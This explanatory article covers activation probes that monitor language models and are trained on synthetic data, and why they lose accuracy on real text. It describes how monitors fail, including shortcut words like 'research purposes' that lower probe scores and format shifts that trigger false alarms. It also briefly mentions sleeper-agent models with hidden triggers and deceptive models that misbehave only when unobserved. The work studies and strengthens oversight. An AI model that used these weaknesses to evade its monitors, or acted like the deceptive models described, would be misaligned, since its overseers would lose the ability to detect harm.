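# Activation probes trained on synthetic data: how well they work on real, multilingual and noisy user text

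## What an activation probe is and why its training data is synthetic

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text, and returns a score for some property of that text, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a word is part of a home address. Developers use probes to monitor deployed models because probes cost very little to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put probes against cyber misuse into Gemini. The Japanese company Rakuten uses probes to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. It worked on this with the interpretability company Goodfire, which describes the project in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Most probes learn from synthetic data, which are examples written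 on request by another language model, but they must work on production traffic, the messages that real users send.

### Activations and the probe formula

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector equals the token's original vector (its embedding) plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Some layers also copy information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector at the end of a sentence can hold a good deal of information about the beginning.

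Most probes take the residual stream at a single layer. Write x for the vector at one token. The probe has a weight for every number in x, collected in a vector w, and one extra number b, the bias:

score = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The dot product w · x multiplies matching entries of w and x and adds the results. The sigmoid function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the text.

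Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A token with activation (2, 0) gives 2·2 − 1·0 − 1 = 3, and a score of σ(3), which is about 0.95. A token with activation (0, 1) gives −2, and a score of about 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag the first token but not the second.

To train a probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the language model, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b until positive examples score near 1 and negative ones near 0. The language model's own weights don't change. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has 8,192 numbers per token in its residual stream, so a linear probe on it learns only 8,193 numbers (8,192 in w, plus b).

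Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing them to thermometers because they measure a network without disturbing it. They explained that a network's layers cannot add information about the input, but put the information already there into a form that a classifier as small as a linear probe can use. In ResNet-50, an image network, a probe after the first block of layers got 94% of validation images wrong, compared with 31% for a probe after the last block.

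The best layer to probe in a language model tends to be somewhere in the middle. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. Accuracy on their synthetic data rose up to layer 30 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers and then slowly declined. They used layer 31.

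### One score for a whole text

The formula gives one score per token, but monitoring usually requires one per message. The rule for turning the token scores into a message score is called pooling. For example, the probe above might give w · x values of 0, 1, 4 and −1 for a four-token message.

| Pooling rule | Calculation, with the bias of −1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0.12 |
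| Mean | (0 + 1 + 4 − 1)/4 − 1 = 0 | 0.50 |
| Maximum | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.95 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.1·0 + 0.2·1 + 0.6·4 + 0.1·(−1) − 1 = 1.5 | 0.82 |

The attention-weighted mean uses a second learned vector, q. Each token's weight is proportional to e^(q · x), and the weights add up to 1. The example uses assumed weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The softmax probe is similar but has no q and computes the weights from the token scores. In practice developers fit w separately for each rule, so real probes' scores for the same message would differ less than those in the example.

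"Maximum" also has different meanings across papers. McKenzie and colleagues score each token with the probe and take the highest score. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) first take the largest value across tokens in each position of the activation vector, then apply the probe. The order matters for the maximum, though not for the mean, where both steps are linear.

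When McKenzie and colleagues tested probes on public datasets unlike their training data, the attention, softmax and mean rules scored highest, with similar results, and the last-token rule consistently did badly. They think this is because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. The maximum rule did nearly as well as the top three on a set of doctor–patient dialogues, where a few specific words may be enough to determine whether the stakes are high. The mean rule is weak on long inputs, where harmless text dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage.

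### Where the activations come from

If the probe reads activations from the same model that answers the user, the only extra computation is the probe's own, because the model already computes those activations to write its reply. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 140 billion for running the same model a second time as a judge.

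*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues on Anthropic's alignment blog, gives figures for how much compute each kind of classifier adds to that of the main model: 0.1% for a probe and 25% for a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size. These figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a later system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and flags suspicious exchanges for a closer check. The whole system adds roughly 1% to compute.

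Goodfire and Rakuten instead ran a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, beside the main one purely for its activations, and call it a sidecar. This saves less computation because the sidecar has to process every message, but additional probes can share the same activations with almost no extra computation. Rakuten's deployed probes also pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many.

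### Classifiers that read only the text

The alternative to a probe is a text-based classifier, which takes only the text as input. In papers it is also called a black-box or output-based classifier. It comes in two versions.

A prompted language model receives the message together with an instruction, such as to decide whether the conversation is high-stakes. This requires a good prompt but no training examples. Kramár and colleagues take the verdict from the model's written answer. McKenzie and colleagues compare the probabilities the model assigns to two preset answers, which gives a graded score and avoids the problem of models refusing to discuss the text. They tried four prompt templates and found that the choice could greatly change the results, especially for smaller models.

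A fine-tuned classifier needs training examples. McKenzie and colleagues replaced the final layer of several Llama and Gemma models with a linear classification head, then trained each whole network on the same synthetic data as their probes. The Rakuten project fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than the sidecar.

Like a probe, a classifier fine-tuned on synthetic data has to generalize from that data to real text. A prompted model isn't trained on the synthetic examples, so its errors on real text must have another cause.

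### Why the training text is synthetic

Developers often aren't allowed to train probes on real messages, though these would be the natural training material. Rakuten wanted to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in its users' messages, and training on those messages would have meant training on customers' personal data. Goodfire therefore trained every classifier in the project on synthetic text. It had no access to Rakuten's production data, so it couldn't examine the messages the probes would be used on.

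Even when real data is available, it may contain almost no examples of what a probe is meant to detect. Cunningham and colleagues assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of production traffic. A developer could read a great many messages before finding one request about biological weapons.

Tyagi and Heimersheim consider misbehaviour by the AI system itself, where developers might have one to three confirmed cases against thousands of ordinary ones. Confirmed cases could be this scarce because safety training worked, or because a deceptive model misbehaves only rarely or only when it expects to get away with it. They simulated this scarcity with spam email, starting from one to ten real spam messages and having GPT-4o-mini write more. Doubling the spam examples with generated messages helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Multiplying them by ten or twenty made results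 worse, particularly when there were very few real messages. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began responding to GPT-4o-mini's style. Some of the generated messages were also highly similar.

For some behaviours, there are no real positive examples to train on. Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to turn dangerous when a hidden trigger appeared. The probes were trained on generic written pairs in which someone asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and it answers yes in one version and no in the other. These pairs contained neither the trigger nor the dangerous behaviour, but the probes detected almost perfectly when the sleeper agents turned dangerous. The models were built for the experiment, however, so the result does not settle how well generic pairs would work on a model whose misbehaviour arose by accident.

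Checkervarty (2026) writes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that the training data for monitoring probes is "almost always synthetic" because labelled conversations are scarcest for the concepts developers most want to monitor. In his procedure, which is typical, he gives a generator model a one-line task, a paragraph defining the class, one hand-written example and a request for a batch of new, varied conversations, and repeats this until he has 300 per class. The conversations need no separate labelling because the developer requests each one as a positive or a negative example.

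Asking a model for examples may not be enough to get usable text. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied on giveaway words. They switched to generating situations first and then messages in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. They then discarded ambiguous cases and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor".

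Some probes are trained on real text as well as synthetic text. Kramár and colleagues used real Gemini traffic, with personal data removed, as their harmless examples. Cybersecurity experts curated the short attack prompts, and language models generated the multi-turn conversations.

### The metrics

Suppose a test set holds 100 harmful messages and 1,000 harmless ones, and a probe with some fixed threshold produces these counts:

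| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 |
| Harmless | 10 | 990 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful messages the probe catches, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless messages it flags, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. This probe's TPR at 1% FPR is therefore 60%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 60 of 70, or 86%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.71.

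AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It can't be calculated from such a table, because the table uses a single threshold and AUROC covers all of them. If two harmful messages score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the harmful message scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

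A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds a developer could use. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 on their public test datasets, yet their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues replace plain AUROC with a version on a logarithmic scale that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

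Whether missed detections or false alarms matter more depends on the job. Goodfire prioritized recall for Rakuten because the main concern was missing an address. Kramár and colleagues, who screen many ordinary requests, weighted false alarms on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They were far more lenient about false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble the harmful class in topic and wording, such as a request to explain a famous data breach.

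### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. The inputs can change while the labels keep their meaning. For example, Rakuten's production messages varied more in format and length than the synthetic ones, but what counted as a phone number was the same in both.

The proportions of the classes can change too. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. If the probe from the table received 100 harmful messages and 100,000 harmless ones, with each class otherwise unchanged, it would still catch 60 harmful messages and flag 1% of the harmless ones, but that 1% would now be 1,000 false alarms. Precision would fall from 86% to under 6% and F1 from 0.71 to 0.10, while recall and AUROC would stay the same.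 Both kinds of change can occur together, as they did at Rakuten, where the mix of personal-data types also differed from the synthetic set.

Finally, the same label can mean different things in different studies. In Cunningham and colleagues' data, "harmful" describes a prompt that seeks information about building biological weapons. For Checkervarty, it describes a reply that could plausibly injure a person if someone followed it. If a user asks how to build such a weapon and the assistant refuses, the conversation is harmful under the first definition but not the second. A probe that had learned one definition perfectly would misclassify that conversation under the other, however realistic its training text.

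## Why probes trained on synthetic text lose accuracy on real text

Training a probe means searching for the weights that best separate the positive examples from the negative ones. If the generator gave the two classes different vocabularies or lengths, those differences also show up in the activations, and the fitted weights will use them along with the property the developer wanted. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the concept is a shortcut, and a shortcut that comes from the way a generator writes is also an artefact. Real users don't reproduce the generator's artefacts, so a probe that relies on them loses accuracy in production.

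On real text, a probe can rank messages less accurately, so that harmful messages outscore harmless ones less often and AUROC falls. The scores can also all drift up or down without hurting the ranking, which leaves the old threshold in the wrong place. A small example with invented numbers shows both.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first, x₁, measures the concept, such as how harmful a request is. The second, x₂, measures an artefact, such as how often the text uses dramatic phrases common in the generator's output. In the synthetic data, harmful examples average (1, 2) and harmless ones average (−1, −2). Within each class, the two numbers vary independently around these averages, each in a bell curve with variance 1. The artefact therefore separates the class averages twice as widely as the concept does.

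With equal numbers in each class, the log-odds that a text is harmful are

½[(x₁ + 1)² − (x₁ − 1)²] + ½[(x₂ + 2)² − (x₂ − 2)²] = 2x₁ + 4x₂

Given enough data, a linear probe will learn w = (2, 4) and b = 0. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags a text whenever x₁ + 2x₂ is above 0. For harmful examples, this sum has a mean of 1 + 2·2 = 5 and a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, so its standard deviation is √5 ≈ 2.24. The probe catches Φ(5/√5) = Φ(2.24) = 98.7% of them, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The harmless class is a mirror image, so overall accuracy is also 98.7%.

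If the artefact averages 0 in both classes in real text, with the same variance, the sum averages 1 for harmful messages and −1 for harmless ones, and accuracy falls to Φ(1/√5) = 67%. The difference between the sums for a random harmful message and a random harmless one averages 2 and has a variance of 10, so AUROC is Φ(2/√10) = 0.74. A probe that used only x₁ would be right Φ(1) = 84% of the time. The fitted probe does worse because it gives the artefact, which is now pure noise, twice the weight of x₁.

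Finally, suppose real users write more dramatically about everything, which raises the artefact by 1 in both classes and every sum by 2. The order of the messages doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.74. But the average sum for harmless messages rises from −1 to 1, which raises false alarms from 33% to 67%.

| Probe and data | Recall | False alarms | Accuracy | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
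| Both features, synthetic text | 98.7% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.999 | 98% |
| Both features, real text, artefact averages 0 | 67% | 33% | 67% | 0.74 | 8% |
| Both features, real text, artefact averages 1 | 91% | 67% | 62% | 0.74 | 8% |
| Concept only, any of these texts | 84% | 16% | 84% | 0.92 | 37% |

If the artefact had dropped by 1 instead, false alarms would have fallen to 9% and recall to 33%. A developer might easily miss the loss of recall, since fewer alarms can look like an improvement.

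Raising the cut-off on the sum from 0 to 2 cancels the upward shift but only brings accuracy back to 67%. No threshold can do better, because the ranking is poor, and improving the ranking means changing w. Validating on synthetic data would not reveal the problem either. The two-feature probe scores 98.7% on that data and the concept-only probe 84%, so a developer choosing between them would pick the one that does worse on real text.

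### Stock words

Vocabulary is the easiest artefact to see. McKenzie and colleagues had already removed training examples that could be classified by word counts alone, but their attention probe still reacted to single words. It classified a message asking whether it was wrong to have collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes. Without the word "emergency", it classified the same message as low-stakes. Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous situation, because the synthetic data used such wording for low-stakes cases.

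Respectable vocabulary could lower the probe's score for harmful prompts, such as those advocating "responsible money laundering". In another prompt, the probe scored the word "jammer" high but gave the most attention weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classified the whole message as low-stakes. Jokes sometimes lowered the score too, but McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the language model itself may have misread the writer's intent in those cases, which better training data for the probe wouldn't fix. They found these errors using about 100 prompts written by hand to trick the probe, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would trigger them.

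Probes for malicious prompts have the same weakness. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) summarises experiments by Wang and colleagues (2025) on probes that were over 98% accurate on data like their training data. On other datasets, the probes' accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, and classifiers that only count short word sequences did as well as the probes. Wang and colleagues also tried trigger words from XSTest, a public test set with many harmless requests that sound dangerous, and got false-positive rates of 40% to 80%.

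### When the source predicts the label

Developers often take harmful examples from one collection and harmless examples from another. Any feature that differs between the collections, such as a greeting, a formatting habit or a typical length, then helps predict the label. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) measured how well prompt length alone separates harmful from harmless prompts. The AUROC was 0.688 for harmful requests from AdvBench against ordinary instructions from Alpaca, two public datasets that researchers often pair for this purpose. It was only 0.534 for the harmful and harmless halves of XSTest, which were written to resemble each other.

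Synthetic data can have the same problem when a developer combines generated positive examples with real negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspected that this happened in their spam experiment.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, including jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model processes) and harmless text such as company emails from Enron. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a larger related one. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising a prompt's dataset was often enough to know its label. A linear classifier identified the source dataset with 89% accuracy from raw activations and 96.6% from sparse-autoencoder features.

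Cross-validation, the usual check, splits the examples at random, so every dataset appears in both the training and test portions. Fomin compared it with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a probe on all datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. For a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Across four models, it fell from above 0.99 to between 0.829 and 0.920. The official test splits did not reveal this drop because they came from the same sources as the training data, and the Llama probe scored 0.997 on them.

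The size of the loss depended heavily on the dataset. Accuracy on the Enron emails fell from 99.2% when other Enron emails were in the training data to 82.6% when none were, so the probe wrongly flagged about one in six ordinary business emails. On a mixed prompt-injection set called SafeGuard, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Results also varied by language model. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, while probes on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

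Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points even among five datasets that contain both classes in reasonable proportions, so single-class datasets don't seem to explain the whole drop. The five datasets presumably differ in other ways too, such as in the kinds of attack they contain.

Fomin also looked for shortcuts among the 50 sparse-autoencoder features with the largest weights. He counted a feature as a shortcut if leaving out one of the datasets cut its weight by more than half or reversed its sign. 28% of the features on Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts, as were 44% on Gemma-3-27B. Stricter or looser cut-offs than one half gave between 14% and 56% on Llama. Deleting all 14 Llama shortcuts barely changed AUROC, because other features carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

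When Fomin deleted the dataset signal more thoroughly, by removing the 16 directions in activation space that best predicted the dataset, accuracy on new datasets dropped by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The artefact and the concept seem to overlap in real activations, so deleting one removes part of the other, unlike in the two-feature example, where x₂ could be deleted separately. Seven standard methods for making classifiers robust to new sources changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

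David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test with 29 public datasets and five probe designs on Llama-3.1-8B. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 under cross-validation. On new datasets, the five designs averaged between 0.81 and 0.92, with an attention probe doing best. These averages cover only the seven datasets with both classes, which AUROC requires. The losses were much larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where the linear probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts under cross-validation but only 38.9% on the new datasets. David and colleagues reset the threshold for each dataset, so the drop must have come from the probe's scores separating malicious from benign prompts less well.

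They also found that scores shifted between datasets. One design's AUROC averaged 0.844 within each dataset but was 0.747 when they pooled the scores from all seven. The design ranked prompts reasonably well within a dataset, but the same score meant different things in different datasets. Part of this may be due to the test itself, since a separately trained probe scores each left-out dataset. The same caution applies to the 0.912 that Fomin reports, which also pools scores from many probes.

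Both studies use public datasets instead of live traffic. They measure how probes perform on text from a new source, which is always the situation when a probe trained on synthetic text is applied to text from real users. Fomin warns that the result may be too pessimistic or too optimistic for a particular deployment, depending on how closely the datasets resemble its traffic.

### Requests on the same topic with different purposes

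A probe can also use topic as a shortcut. If most harmful training examples are about weapons, drugs or hacking and most harmless ones are about recipes and homework, a probe can do very well by detecting dangerous subjects. A matched-pair test removes this advantage by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in similar wording, so that the main difference is what the person is asking for.

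Schwarz had a language model draft such pairs in English, then reviewed and labelled every one by hand. He trained probes on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, using five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. His main probe, the mean-difference probe, has a weight vector w that points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on new requests from the broad collections, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 matched pairs. Balani and Panda cite figures from an earlier version of the paper, which reported 0.59 to 0.69 for three models on 163 pairs.

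The thresholds failed more badly than the ranking. Schwarz set each one to catch 95% of harmful requests in the broad data and kept it fixed. On the matched pairs, the probes still caught 94% to 100% of harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The same thresholds had flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, so a developer who checked for false alarms only on XSTest would have expected almost none.

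Yet the harmful request in a pair usually scored higher than the harmless one. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored it higher in 58 of the 70 pairs, even though it also flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. A plausible explanation is that a dangerous topic raises both scores by a similar amount, and the harmful purpose adds a little more. This resembles the +1 shift in the two-feature example, but here the shift varies by topic, so a single new threshold can't correct it. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the others, the probes still misclassified 23% to 33% of requests.

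Logistic regression and two non-linear classifiers trained on the same broad data made a different type of error. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests in the pairs, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression was still better than the mean-difference probe at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.89.

These results don't show whether the activations lack the information or the training data didn't isolate it. Classifiers trained on some of the pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on the rest, which suggests that the activations contain the information. But a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.955 when it was also trained on matched pairs. The language model that drafted the pairs apparently left cues in their wording, so the high scores may partly reflect a new shortcut. An automated judge also found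 that only 72% of the pairs framed the request the same way in both texts.

Two other comparisons are more favorable to the activations. When trained on the broad data, the word-counting classifiers fell from about 0.98 to between 0.54 and 0.57 on the pairs, close to guessing. The probes kept more of their ranking ability, so they must have used something besides vocabulary. Schwarz also fitted probes to a separate collection of requests in 43 hand-reviewed categories, with a method that corrects for directions in which activations vary a lot regardless of class. Without any labels from the pairs, these probes reached 0.945 to 0.974 on three models. The training data, the method and the choice of tokens all differed from the main experiment, so it isn't clear which of them helped. With thresholds from the same collection, this method and a related one still flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless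 requests.

All the pairs are synthetic, and each consists of cases that are hard to tell apart. The false-alarm rates therefore apply to legitimate questions on sensitive topics. These may be a small part of ordinary traffic, but they could be a large part of what a chemist or a security engineer asks.

### Length, format and class balance

Real conversations can differ greatly from synthetic ones even when the wording is similar, for example in length. McKenzie and colleagues generated synthetic messages of about 20 to 200 words, but the conversations in their test sets were up to 4,000 tokens long. When they trained on synthetic messages of one length and tested on another, length had no significant effect. Tone, language and type of prompt made no significant difference either. But GPT-4o wrote all of those messages, so these tests couldn't detect an artefact that they all shared. Nor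 could they measure the effect of kinds of conversation that were missing from the data.

An unfamiliar format can push nearly every probe score over the threshold for flagging text. One of the datasets that David and colleagues held out, APIGen-MT, contains harmless multi-turn conversations in which an assistant uses software tools. At the standard threshold of 0.5, all five probe designs flagged more than 97% of these conversations. The other 28 datasets included single-turn tool use and little multi-turn material, but the experiment doesn't isolate which aspect of the format caused the failure.

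The effect of which token a probe reads also depends on the text's format. When Fomin moved a probe from the last token of the user's message to the final token before the reply, detection on HarmBench, a new dataset of harmful requests, rose from 43% to 65%. The same change cut detection from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a set of prompt injections hidden in emails.

Class balance is simpler, because it affects only the threshold. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts gives accurate probabilities for that mix. If a share p of real messages is harmful, the correct log-odds for a message become

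w · x + b + ln(p / (1 − p))

If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the last term is about −6.9 for every message. A score of 0.99, which means odds of 99 to 1 on the balanced data, then means odds of 99 to 999, or a 9% chance that the message is harmful. A developer who knows p can make this correction without retraining the probe, as long as the texts within each class haven't also changed.

### One language model as writer and labeller

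When a developer prompts a model for harmful examples and labels the outputs as harmful, the probe learns the model's definition of harm, which may differ from the developer's.

Using the same model to generate the training data and label the test data can hide these errors. GPT-4o wrote and filtered the training data for McKenzie and colleagues, and it also labelled the public conversations in their test sets. They acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes". If so, the probes would be scored as correct for matching GPT-4o even where most people would disagree with it. To check, they had people label part of the data. These people agreed substantially with GPT-4o, sometimes more than they agreed with each other. The probes did worse on datasets where the human labellers disagreed more.

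The labelling procedure also made the test easier than live monitoring, because it removed borderline conversations that a deployed probe would have to score. GPT-4o rated how high the stakes were in each conversation from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues then dropped conversations rated from 4 to 7, along with those where GPT-4o reported low confidence, from both the training data and the test sets.

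However, disputed labels don't explain the losses on matched pairs. Schwarz had a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, label all 900 requests from his four sets of pairs without seeing his labels, and its labels matched his on 94.2%. Leaving out the pairs with conflicting labels changed AUROC by no more than 0.023, far less than the drop from the broad data to the pairs.

### Probes that transfer well

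Some probes trained on synthetic text do work on text that people wrote. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six public test sets, five of which consist of natural text. Probes on smaller models did nearly as well, with 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier trained on the same synthetic data but using only word statistics scored far lower, so stock words can't explain most of the probes' performance.

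These probes also couldn't have succeeded by detecting which collection a conversation came from. Each test set contains equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations from a single collection, and its AUROC compares only those conversations. This is stronger evidence of transfer than a result from a test that takes its positives from one collection and its negatives from another. But the conversations weren't matched by topic, so a probe could still have benefited from topic differences, such as medicine versus dinner.

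Results also varied between the six sets. On a collection of mental-health conversations, the probes did worse than almost all the text-based classifiers, and McKenzie and colleagues could not identify why. On most of the sets, the probes gave lower scores than GPT-4o's ratings warranted. A developer who kept the threshold from the synthetic data would therefore have missed some high-stakes conversations that the probes ranked correctly.

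## How much synthetic data a probe needs, and of which kinds

In earlier research, using more kinds of training data mostly helped probes more than using more examples of each kind. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to recognise factually correct answers. A probe trained on one public dataset was right 82% of the time on that dataset but only 54% of the time on eight others, where guessing would score 50%. Training on 41 datasets raised accuracy on the same eight to about 70%. Accuracy generally kept rising as they added tasks, but 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Kramár and colleagues also found that their probes needed diverse training data to generalise broadly.

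This advice doesn't give a total that developers can apply to other concepts. Ten examples from each of 41 datasets is about 400 examples, but a different concept might need 50 or 5,000. The amount also depends on the type of probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention and softmax probes needed a minimum amount of synthetic data to perform their best, while mean-pooling probes did better with small training sets.

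### Three concepts and fourteen test sets

Checkervarty held the type of probe fixed and measured how the amount of data it needs depends on the concept it monitors. He used three concepts, each with several public test sets.

| Concept | Positive examples | Kinds of conversation, one per test set | Test conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | The situation could lead to serious harm | Chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor–patient dialogues, AI agents using software tools | 4,408 |
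| Harmful reply | Following the assistant's reply could injure someone | Decisions by an AI in an institutional role, everyday requests, requests that call for a refusal, personal dilemmas | 866 |
| Instruction followed | The reply does what the user asked | Needless refusals, stereotyped answers, contradicted sources, exaggeration, outdated answers about documents, outdated answers in chats | 1,188 |

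The high-stakes test sets are four of the six that McKenzie and colleagues used. For the other two concepts, all but one of the test sets pair a positive and a negative reply to the same user message, so a probe can't tell the two apart by topic.

Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained softmax probes on Gemma-3-27B with between 10 and 590 examples, usually with eight random draws per size, and repeated the main experiments on three smaller models. Probes trained on part of the test data reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for every concept, so the activations contain the information a probe needs, and any large shortfall comes from the synthetic data.

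The results below are for Gemma and for prompts that described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Each range covers the four generators.

| Concept | AUROC with 80 examples | AUROC with 590 examples | Loss from using 80 instead of 590 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.91–0.93 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Harmful reply | 0.80–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.01–0.06 |
| Instruction followed | 0.60–0.80 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.08–0.21 |

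Eighty examples were nearly enough for the first two concepts. Instruction probes needed at least 350 examples, and with two of the generators they were still improving at 590.

### The level and the half-gain size

A learning curve shows how a probe's score changes as the training set grows. Two curves can flatten at the same size but at very different scores, so Checkervarty fitted each one with a formula that separates speed from final performance:

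A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

A(n) is the AUROC with n training examples. L is the value where the curve starts, U is the value it approaches, and k sets its steepness. The half-gain size m is the number of examples that gives half of the total improvement, U − L, because the denominator is 2 when n equals m.

The median half-gain size (m) was 22 examples for both high-stakes and harmful replies, and 164 for instructions. Suppose two curves both rise from 0.50 towards 0.95, with k = 1. With m = 22, the probe reaches 0.85 at 80 examples and 0.93 at 590. With m = 164, it reaches only 0.65 and 0.85. On these curves, getting 90% of the improvement takes nine times the half-gain size, or about 200 and 1,500 examples respectively. The half-gain size is therefore too low a target for the number of examples to generate.

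Checkervarty then compared the half-gain sizes of 383 curves on a logarithmic scale. The choice of test set explained 42% to 45% of the variance, mostly because the sets cover different concepts. The generator, the probed model and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%. About half of the variance was unexplained, and some of that was noise from the random draws. Within the instruction concept, the generator mattered about as much as the test set.

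The individual estimates are imprecise. On a third of the curves that rose, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten. Checkervarty also had to leave out curves that stayed flat, including 49 for instruction probes that never did better than guessing, so the median of 164 describes only the cases in which the probe learned something.

The three concepts kept roughly the same order on the smaller models, but ten of the eighteen average curves for those models were still rising at 590 examples. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest, barely learned the instruction concept.

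### Testing whether one kind of conversation teaches another

Instruction probes might need more data because each kind of instruction failure is hard to learn. Alternatively, each kind might be easy but teach the probe little about the others. Checkervarty separated these explanations with a coverage test. For outdated answers in chats, for example, it works as follows:

1. Train probes only on examples of outdated answers in chats, using training sets of increasing size.
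2. Train probes on the whole mix of six kinds.
3. Train probes on the mix without outdated answers in chats.
4. Score all these probes on the test set of outdated answers in chats and compare the three learning curves.

The ratio R is the half-gain size for the whole mix divided by the half-gain size for the target kind alone. R is 1 if examples of all six kinds are equally useful for the target kind. R is 6 if examples of the other five kinds don't help, because then only about one example in six is useful. A second measure, G, is the improvement from the mix without the target kind divided by the improvement from the whole mix.

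Checkervarty also measured transfer, T, by training a probe on one kind and calculating its AUROC on the other kinds in the same collection. This requires no learning curves. He ran the tests separately on generated conversations and on conversations from the same public sources as the test sets. None of the second group, which he calls real samples, came from live traffic, and some contain template refusals or replies rewritten by a language model.

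Each cell below gives the median for generated samples, then for real ones.

| Measure | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, target kind alone | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
| Half-gain size, whole mix | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| R | 1.2 / 1.5 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 5.3 / 4.7 |
| G | 95% / 95% | 90% / 76% | 67% / 51% |
| T | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

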